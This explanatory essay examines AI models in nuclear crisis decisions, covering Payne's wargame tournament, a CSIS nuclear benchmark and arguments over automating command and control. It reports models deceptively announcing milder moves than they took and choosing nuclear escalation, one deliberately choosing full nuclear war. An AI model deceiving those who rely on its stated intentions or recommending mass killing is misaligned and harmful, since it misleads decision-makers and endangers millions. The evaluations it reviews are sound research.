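*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), published in February 2026, made such games famous. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. Over the 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

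On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Payne gave each option a number, with a tactical nuclear strike at 450 and full nuclear war at 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions.

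The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also added accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made it knew the increase was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
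| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Share of its games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Announced and actual moves roughly matched | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Most extreme move it chose deliberately | Threat to destroy cities | Final warning before a strategic strike | Full nuclear war |

Payne describes the gaps between announcements and moves as deception, and Claude's pattern is the clearest example. At low levels of conflict, its moves matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the nuclear range, 60 to 70 per cent of its moves were more severe than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. It is hard to know whether the written reasoning caused these choices or only accompanied them, but an opponent who relied on the announcements would have been misled either way.

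GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than any other model's between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical strike level in one of six games, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. With a deadline, it did so in all eight.

In one deadline game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. An accident also caused GPT-5.2's other full nuclear war. Gemini's full nuclear war was a deliberate choice, made on turn 4 of a scenario in which it was told that the side striking first would probably survive.

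Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and become dangerous when time runs out. This seems plausible, but his games cannot separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. The prompt for the plot scenario also contained the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges the problem. To isolate the effect of time, he would need to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

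### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports widely quoted Payne's figure of 95 per cent, which is the share of games (20 out of 21) in which at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

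The models chose nuclear weapons in at most about 11 per cent of their decisions, not 95 per cent. Payne lists 28 choices at level 450 or above that left the opponent another turn to respond. If both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices. The rate per game can be much higher than the rate per choice because the two sides made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 96 per cent of games would contain at least one nuclear choice.

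The figure may also include some games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Two of the options above 450 are threats against cities, so if Payne applied his threshold literally, a game that reached one of them without a strike would count.

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it did not directly test the New York Post's claim that AI models are "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which is a reason to think the claim is right, but Payne points out that this record is only 80 years long and that a severe enough crisis might have broken it.

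### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI published a larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It uses single multiple-choice questions instead of the long game. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of which are about escalation in a crisis. The other 75 are divided equally between arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

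The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by filling in the names of real countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

In a simulated crisis, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8 per cent of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM, another Chinese model). Choosing at random would have produced a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time.

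Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model did.

A model that was forceful in one area was often mild in another. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The models advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of answers.

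On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike had less effect than the country being advised. These sentences raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

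The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question, which is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone seeking advice from them. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of prompts and Gemini on 13 per cent.

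If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five for a given crisis, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five officers asking separately will. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, however. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

### How much the games determine the answers

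GPT-5.2 was tested in Payne's tournament, in the benchmark, and in Touchent's (2026) *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. It reached the tactical strike level in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament, chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers, and launched in all of Touchent's English-language runs. These rates count different things, but the settings probably explain much of the gap.

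In Touchent's experiment, only one country has nuclear weapons, its leaders expect to win, and launching guarantees victory without retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians. Touchent presented the task as a board game, so a model that launches may be following the game's instructions. Even so, when the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 per cent of the time with an English prompt but only 17 per cent of the time with a Japanese one. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent.

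Payne's rules rewarded escalation in a less obvious way. The side that chose the more severe move usually gained ground, and millions of deaths did not make either side lose the game. This may make it less surprising that no model used any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, and he may be right, since a losing leader sometimes needs to concede. But the scenarios described backing down as disastrous, and under the scoring rules it usually was.

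The prompt can also make a model less likely to escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran the calm scenario of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

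Their result is useful but does not quite support that conclusion, because escalation still rose over the 14 days and they tested only one model in one scenario. If a careful officer can halve the escalation with a 50-word prompt, a careless prompt of the same length might double it, and an officer in a hurry might not notice the effect.

The lack of a human comparison is harder to fix than the prompt. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to people, so nobody knows whether a human staff would have threatened nuclear force in 5 or 30 per cent of the benchmark's crises. Human wargames are also an imperfect guide to how people would act in a real crisis, because the players know that nobody will die. But a person who has a family and has seen photographs of Hiroshima brings experience and knowledge to the game that its rules do not supply.

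Longer games also give a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using them in each decision would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one nuclear strike over 31 independent decisions. Real decisions are not independent, and a model might become more careful after a near miss, but the benchmark's low rates and the high rates in Payne's tournament are still less contradictory than they look.

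### Whether a leader would follow the advice

Peter Singer, a writer on military technology (not the philosopher), thinks researchers are studying the wrong danger. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no leader would give a machine the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgment. He says politicians are too self-confident to do so, elected leaders who proposed it would face public outrage, and dictators are even less willing to share power. He adds that armies want AI mainly to find moving targets in conventional war, while nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions.

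The argument is convincing for a leader who is alive and has time to think. It is weaker against the fear of a decapitation strike, which led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. It also does not refute Payne, who writes that no one proposes letting language models make the decision. He is concerned about models that assess an enemy or prepare options for a person.

Singer himself gives a reason to take that concern seriously. He notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had days to discard their most dangerous early proposals. A president with 13 minutes might choose from the first list of options that staff produced. If a language model drafted that list, it would have influenced the decision even though the president made it, and automation bias would strengthen this influence. Singer would presumably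 reply that presidents overrule their advisers all the time. That is true, but it is harder to do when nobody has had time to prepare an alternative.

The size of this influence is unknown. The benchmark measures what models recommend, and Jensen and colleagues leave the question of whether those recommendations change people's decisions to later research. A good experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, then compare their choices. Until someone runs it, inferring a leader's actions from a model's answers relies mostly on studies of other kinds of software.

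Singer thinks AI raises the risk of nuclear war in other ways, by intensifying an arms race, spreading deception and overconfidence, and guiding weapons that leave less time for a decision. These seem at least as worrying as a bad recommendation, and the dangers can combine. Faster weapons, for example, would give a president more reason to rely on whatever the staff's software had already prepared.

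### What the three camps can use

The Warriors' case is strongest on simulation as a tool for analysts. There have been very few nuclear crises to learn from, but a model can play hundreds of games while the analyst changes one condition at a time. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes simulating a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. Countries in his games tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, rather than when their survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and seldom brought a clear victory.

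Keay says the goal is exploration, not prediction, which is probably the right standard. He reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. But he had given the model insights from wargames along with military doctrine and historical cases, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Such simulations are most useful for finding possibilities that planners overlooked, which they can then examine without trusting the model.

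These studies give much less support to warriors who want automated retaliation. None of the games tested a machine that responds to a confirmed nuclear attack. In Payne's tournament, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves, so threats rarely worked, at least between models. Better evidence for these warriors is the finding that British MPs became less willing to fight when a machine backed the threat.

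The Cassandras' strongest evidence is that the models behave inconsistently. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have found it a cautious adviser, perhaps too cautious. Cassandras can fairly argue that testing such a system in a few scenarios cannot certify it for a crisis. But they would be wrong to say that models choose nuclear war 95 per cent of the time, and they have to accept that all eight models in the benchmark nearly always avoided nuclear use.

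Threats matter more than strikes to evangelists, because brinkmanship consists of threats. The benchmark's models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of crisis answers, and Jensen and colleagues warn that software that offers threats so readily could help normalise them. The results are mixed for evangelists who hope that AI could instead help governments negotiate. The models almost always advised against building nuclear weapons, but GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers let models reject the listed options, all 14 that did so in arms control proposed conditional cooperation, which is roughly what human negotiators do.

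## Why evangelists want AI kept out of brinkmanship

Evangelists object to AI in nuclear crises even when the software works and no one launches a weapon. Imbrie and Buchanan call the evangelists' concerns "more abstract" than those of the Cassandras, who can point to false alarms like Petrov's. Most of the arguments for the evangelists' position come from people who don't call themselves evangelists, and the best known dates from 1981, well before modern AI.

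### Fear as a safeguard

A crisis at the brink ends peacefully only if somebody decides that the danger has become worse than losing the dispute. Evangelists doubt that a machine can make that judgment, since it has no country or family to lose and cannot feel dread.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, makes a similar argument in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, IISS, 2026). According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he draws on Schelling and another classic theorist, Bernard Brodie, to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reassess, all of which depend on people. "Salvific" means saving, and the title refers to errors like Petrov's departure from procedure. Orlando thinks doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in an operator.

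Specialists distinguish between positive control, which ensures that weapons fire when the proper authority orders it, and negative control, which prevents their use otherwise. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a failure of either kind affects how much of a crisis is left to chance. An officer who hesitates weakens positive control and strengthens negative control. Orlando accepts that a Dead Hand would make retaliation more certain, but he thinks the drawbacks outweigh that benefit.

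Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerous accident, such as a plane straying over a border. Either leader can stop the escalation by backing off, and each does so 80 per cent of the time. War follows only if neither backs off, so the chance of war is 0.4 per cent. If one side hands its decision to a machine that never backs off, the chance rises to 2 per cent. If both sides do, it rises to 10 per cent.

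Warriors can reply that the extra danger makes the threat work. In Kahn's game of chicken only the other driver has to be afraid, so evangelists go too far if they say brinkmanship needs fear on both sides. Evangelists have a stronger argument about how crises end. In 1962 the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A machine with a fixed trigger could not have accepted a settlement its programmers had not foreseen. A language model could draft such an offer, but someone would still have to judge whether the trade was worth making.

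Some of Orlando's other evidence supports the Cassandras' case and looks weaker now. He cites simulations in which language models escalated, and he argues that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, show how a small departure from routine can defeat an AI system. Programs can now solve the common picture puzzles, and the models in the 2026 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues almost never chose nuclear use.

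Orlando wants urgent talks on banning AI launch decisions, but he doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance. In a concession that warriors might welcome, he adds that this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because attackers are less likely to strike if they suspect that retaliation may be automatic and free of human conscience. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains by seeming irrational enough to start a war. Yet he concludes that nuclear states would gain no security by actually giving AI the decision. These views are consistent if suspicion alone deters, since a state then gets the benefit without the risk of an accident. But a ban that everybody trusted would remove the suspicion and the deterrence it adds.

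Fear is also an unreliable safeguard, because frightened people sometimes lash out. The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2020) warn that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* calls the assumptions about human psychology behind deterrence "dubious at best". Even Petrov is an awkward example for Orlando, because Petrov believed that most of his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have begun a war.

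The Nobel laureates and nuclear experts who met in Chicago in July 2025 proposed a partial remedy. Their statement, published as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), calls for human control over nuclear command because AI is fallible. It adds that people are fallible too, and asks every nuclear state to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons. That would be a large change in the United States, where the president alone decides.

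Suppose each of two people would wrongly order a launch on 10 per cent of false alarms. If they judge independently and both must agree, they would do so on only 1 per cent. But if each would correctly order retaliation 90 per cent of the time, they would agree to retaliate only 81 per cent of the time. The laureates are in effect trading some positive control for negative control, as Orlando does. The gain in negative control would be smaller if the president could dismiss the second person, and smaller still if the president only had to consult that person.

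### Who answers for the dead

Imbrie and Buchanan report that a former Soviet colonel called Perimeter "very, very nice" because it took a unique responsibility away from senior politicians and the military. He may have meant only that leaders no longer had to choose within minutes. But many evangelists would consider this loss of responsibility the worst thing about such a system. They argue that whoever orders the deaths of millions must be able to understand the order and answer for it. A machine can do neither, so a government that lets a machine give the order has arranged a mass killing that nobody will answer for.

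In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI, alongside experts who included a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that he ruled out entrusting lethal decisions to technology. He also called just war theory "outdated". Johnson's objection that a machine lacks the authority to start a war comes from that theory, so a Catholic critic of automated retaliation who follows Leo on this point would have to rest the case on something else, such as human dignity.

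One objection is that whoever switched the machine on is still responsible, as a person would be who set a trap that killed a burglar. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president could hardly blame the software for following instructions chosen in peacetime. The objection is convincing when the attack closely matches one of the president's plans, but less so when it falls between two of them and the program has to pick one. The president is then responsible for the rule, the engineers for the measure of similarity, and the generals for recommending the purchase, but nobody has decided to kill the particular people who die.

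Few courts would be left to assign blame after a nuclear war, so responsibility matters mainly beforehand, when a leader who expects to bear it may take more care. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* suggests that leaders might hand the decision to AI to escape the judgement of history. Peter Singer, by contrast, thinks that no leader would give up so important a decision. Neither has much evidence about leaders' motives. If Singer is right, the moral argument against handing over the decision rules out something that leaders were unlikely to do anyway. If Common Dreams is right, the wish to avoid blame is now restraining some leaders, and an automatic system would weaken that restraint.

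### Fisher's knife

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and expert on negotiation, worried about the jargon a president might use to start a nuclear war. He imagined a staff meeting that ended with the president approving "SIOP Plan One", named after the American nuclear war plan of the time. Fisher complained that such jargon "holds what is involved at a distance" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2015).

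Fisher proposed implanting a capsule containing the nuclear launch codes next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a heavy butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer by hand. *Roger Fisher on proxy murder*, a post by siawyoung, quotes the lines about the president apologising to the young man and the blood on the White House carpet. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified when he described the idea. One objected that killing someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "He might never push the button."

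Imbrie and Buchanan use the story to argue that AI could make nuclear war even more abstract, and therefore more palatable. Fisher wanted the president to reconsider at the last moment. A neural network with control of the knife would use it without hesitating or understanding what it had done.

The Pentagon friend had a point about deterrence, because American threats of retaliation would be less frightening if an enemy knew that the president could not bring himself to kill one officer. Fisher would presumably answer that a president who cannot kill one innocent person should not kill tens of millions. They disagree about whether disgust at killing distorts a judgement about nuclear war or should be part of it.

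There is evidence that distance from the victims matters, but also that bringing death closer can make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 2,957 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war, in which between 100 and 40,000 American troops would die, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half were told 2 million. One group read only about political opposition to the war, with no figure for military deaths.

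Support for the strike grew as projected troop losses rose, even among people opposed to nuclear weapons. Projected losses of just 100 troops were enough to produce significant support for the larger strike, and support fell when the story mentioned no troop deaths. People were less willing to use the bomb to cut losses from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero, although both strikes saved 8,000 troops.

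The researchers attribute part of this to psychic numbing, in which people feel less about each victim as the number of victims grows. Enemy civilians became a statistic, while a smaller number of "our troops" still aroused concern. Fisher's proposal works because the person in front of the president is a reason not to launch. In a real war, the president may picture American soldiers most clearly, and their deaths would be a reason to launch. Making war less abstract therefore favours restraint only if it also makes enemy deaths more vivid.

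The experiment did not involve AI, so it cannot show that software would make the numbing worse, but it does suggest one way it could. Later in the survey, participants saw the ground war and both strikes side by side. The researchers found that people appalled by a strike that kills thousands may come to accept it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative kills millions. A program that gave a president three options, one of them monstrous, could make the middle one look moderate without recommending anything. Human staff can also present options in a misleading way, but Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

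An evangelist might instead want AI to make the consequences of a strike less abstract. A program could show the president the streets under each target and estimate how many schools are there. The same researchers recommend decision-support systems that allow for the limits of human thinking. Using AI this way is probably more practical than the knife. The argument from abstraction is therefore an objection to some uses of AI and a reason to try others.

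### A technology meant for human good

Some evangelists would refuse military work altogether. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling the company's chief executive that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

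Maven had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and its software left the decision to attack to people. The employees objected to the purpose of the work and to the damage it might do to public trust in Google. That objection is broader than one about launch authority, and harder to defend in this case. Computers have served both hospitals and nuclear forces for decades, and pattern-recognition technology has no single purpose that military use would violate.

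The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also called the Rome Declaration, describes an AI race beginning during a nuclear arms race. It calls on governments and companies to share the benefits of AI, promote uses that serve human wellbeing, and show restraint in the most destabilising uses. Both sharing and restraint require rivals to cooperate. The declaration argues that AI-enabled information warfare destroys the shared facts on which trust and verification depend. If governments see each new model as a possible weapon, they will also have less reason to share it with rivals or let them inspect it. Military AI could therefore undermine the cooperation evangelists want, even if it never causes an accident.

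More than 200 people took part in the assembly near Rome in July 2026. They included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that religious leaders from several faiths and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part. Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on the panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, according to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). The employees' presence doesn't commit their companies to the declaration.

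The declaration is partly evangelist, but it also asks for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, which is closer to what Cassandras want. It rejects the belief that lasting security can rest on fear, so its supporters would object even to brinkmanship conducted entirely by people. Orlando wants frightened people in charge because fear keeps deterrence stable. He agrees with the declaration's supporters about keeping AI out of brinkmanship but disagrees with them about almost everything else. The Chicago declaration takes a position between the two, acknowledging that fear of nuclear war has helped to preserve some stability but calling permanent reliance on it "a reckless gamble".

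People with long military careers have also argued for keeping AI away from the president's decision. In Stars and Stripes (2025), a retired Air Force officer who commanded a nuclear mission wing and supports "peace through strength" calls using AI at that level "reckless technological overreach". People can therefore reach the evangelists' conclusion without the anti-military bias that Buchanan and Imbrie noticed among evangelists.

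### What a refusal can achieve

After Google withdrew from Project Maven, other companies continued the work, and Palantir became a main supplier. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge about weapons from its principles. OpenAI had already removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. Common Dreams says that OpenAI cut the language from its charter, but the ban was in its usage policies, which a company can change more easily than its charter.

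Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the pressure on a company that keeps restrictions on its AI. In February 2026, *Code Red for Humanity?* (Marcus, 2026) described reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until a Friday afternoon to allow unrestricted use of its systems. The disputed uses included mass surveillance and guiding autonomous weapons. A rule against autonomous weapons would presumably cover a machine that launched nuclear missiles by itself, but it might not cover a program that summarised warning data or drafted the president's options.

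The usual objection to refusing is that others can still do the work. This applies strongly to the Google employees' refusal, since the Pentagon could find another supplier and the result was much the same for people targeted by drones. A refusal achieves more when few companies can do the work, or when it persuades competitors to adopt the same rule. It could also do harm if the contract goes to a company that tests its software less carefully.

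The objection is weaker against a government that refuses to automate launch. An American automated launch system would add a second source of accidents without cancelling out a Russian one. If Horowitz is right that secure forces make automation unnecessary, a country that has them can refuse automation regardless of what its rivals do.

Evangelists find it harder to say what they want to exclude. The Rome Declaration says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, and it calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The first demand is clear, but the second depends on the meaning of "reckless", since a government could claim it was being careful with almost any system it had tested. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, thinks the declaration's practical value will depend on whether governments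 turn its principles into rules.

Two experts who take the risks seriously reach similar conclusions about the vagueness of slogans such as "keep AI out". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general, would leave launch decisions to human leaders alone, but his subtitle calls the rest "even more complicated than you think". Lin writes that the mostly negative view of AI in nuclear systems has some basis but covers only a small part of what analysts should discuss. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that integration is already under way without adequate safeguards. The Rome Declaration also supports fail-safe reviews, in which a country searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail or be misused. Slogans such as "keep AI out" give reviewers little help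 in deciding what to remove.

### If the machines become reliable

The Chicago declaration calls for human control because AI is fallible. A Cassandra could accept this reasoning and drop the demand if AI became reliable enough. Evangelists differ from Cassandras in attaching no such condition to human control. The Rome Declaration, for example, states that an automated system should *never* make the final decision.

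Evangelists would have to make some concessions. Suppose that leaders mistake 1 in 100 serious false alarms for a real attack, and that a checking program would reduce this to 1 in 1,000. Over ten such alarms, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would fall from about 10 per cent to 1 per cent. It would be dangerous to refuse the program because AI should serve only peaceful purposes. The laureates in Chicago wanted leaders to have more time to check whether information was reliable, which good software could help to give them, and did not ask for such programs to be refused.

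But even a perfect detector would show only that an attack had taken place. Somebody would still have to decide whether to kill tens of millions of people in reply, after deterrence had failed and when doing so might save nobody. A British submarine commander who opens the prime minister's letter can at least refuse an order to fire. An automatic system fixes the decision in advance for every attack, including one ordered by a dictator whose people had no say in it.

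Warriors can answer that the certainty of retaliation prevents the attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack kills 50 million people and retaliation kills another 50 million. If human leaders would retaliate half the time, an attack leads to 75 million deaths on average. A perfect machine would always retaliate, so the total would be 100 million. The machine therefore saves lives on average only if it makes an attack more than a quarter less likely. If the leaders would retaliate 90 per cent of the time anyway, the average is 95 million deaths, and the machine needs to cut the risk of an attack by only a little over 5 per cent. But it would also add little certainty, so it might not achieve even that.

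This calculation gives enemy deaths the same weight as one's own. A government that counted only its own people would want the machine if it reduced the chance of attack at all, since the 50 million deaths from retaliation would all be abroad. Many evangelists think AI should benefit humanity as a whole, so they have a reason to count deaths on both sides. But if the machine deterred well enough, even that count would favor it. People who believe nobody may delegate mass killing would still reject it, and better machine learning cannot settle whether that belief is right.

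## Which nuclear tasks each camp would automate

Most of the work in a nuclear force is support work, such as replacing worn parts, studying satellite photographs and keeping intruders out of networks. Someone who would never let a machine order a launch may still welcome one for maintenance, so the camps mostly disagree about tasks that fall between maintenance and launch decisions.

In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its NC3 systems, and published the transcript as *PONI Live Debate* (2025). Sarah Mineiro, a specialist in military space systems, argued that it should. She would use AI for almost everything except releasing nuclear weapons automatically with no human on the loop, though she admitted she was probably exaggerating a little for the sake of the debate.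 Paul Scharre, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) with Michael Depp, called AI "completely unreliable" and opposed using it in nuclear decisions, but he was happy for engineers to design computer chips with it and for aircraft to have autopilots.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin offers five principles for judging the cases in between.

1. People are still the most important part of nuclear command.
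2. The risk of using AI depends on a country's weapons and launch policy.
3. Governments should not expect agreements that limit nuclear AI, because nobody could verify them.
4. A government can reduce the risk by restricting its own uses of AI.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

To help governments apply the fourth principle, Lin gives six signs that a use is less risky.

- A mistake would do little harm.
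- Businesses are already doing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- People can check the output against a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
- An independent safeguard can limit the worst consequences.

Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more of these tests it meets, though he does not add them up into a score. But a program that could start a war by mistake would not become acceptable by passing the other five tests. It seems better to apply those five more strictly the more harm a mistake could do.

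Few evangelists have gone through the tasks one by one, so some of their positions below are inferences from the Rome Declaration, whose supporters reject automated launch and "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command.

### Maintenance, cyber defence and intelligence

Predictive maintenance software uses the records of many missiles or aircraft to estimate when a part will fail, so that technicians can replace it shortly beforehand. A mistake usually wastes a spare part or keeps one aircraft on the ground, so the task passes nearly all of Lin's tests. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), General Jack Shanahan, director of the Pentagon's AI centre, chose to start with low-risk projects such as predicting breakdowns in helicopter engines before moving on to intelligence and targeting.

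Software could also help keep track of the weapons. In 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours, during which a crew flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing. When a questioner at the CSIS debate suggested that an automated alert might have helped, Scharre agreed that simple checks could be useful. Lin would use AI to flag signs of trouble, such as debt or drug use, among people who have access to nuclear weapons, and to recognise authorised people by the way they walk. A program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of reliable people would flag about 100 in a force of 10,000, so a human would have to review each case.

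All three camps can accept most of this. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety. Evangelists who refuse all military work, as some Google employees did over Project Maven, presumably wouldn't build even the maintenance program.

Cyber defence software learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was still making progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear operations were not its priority. If the software only alerts an engineer, the main dangers are missed intruders and too many alarms. If it can disconnect a machine by itself, it might cut off a radar during a crisis, when traffic is bound to look unusual. Cassandras therefore have reason to accept alerts but resist automatic disconnection. Warriors could reply that an attacker who uses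 AI may move too fast for an engineer to stop.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help a country disable an enemy's nuclear command system. He expects defenders to use AI too, and to rely on several networks that run different software. An attacker would struggle to test its malware, since trying it on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

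In intelligence, AI would search satellite images and intercepted signals for launchers, submarines and other targets. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures for training the software. The software could mistake a decoy for a launcher or miss a real one under netting. Scharre told the CSIS audience that identifying launchers is a sensible use of AI because there is a right answer. He would not let AI predict a surprise attack, because that prediction depends on context and there are no examples to learn from.

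Arms controllers worry more about what happens when the tracking works. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that countries that lose confidence in their ability to retaliate may strike first in a crisis or build more weapons. So although tracking is one of the more reliable uses of AI, it is one of the worst in its effect on the enemy.

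### Warning, planning and advice

Mineiro wants machines to classify objects and calculate flight paths so that the president has more of the 25 to 30 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, agrees. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning.

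Mineiro also said that AI already processes data from the warning sensors. Eight months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. They probably mean different things by AI. Mineiro used a definition from American law that covers most programs that make predictions or recommendations, and she acknowledged that people in the room would define AI in many different ways.

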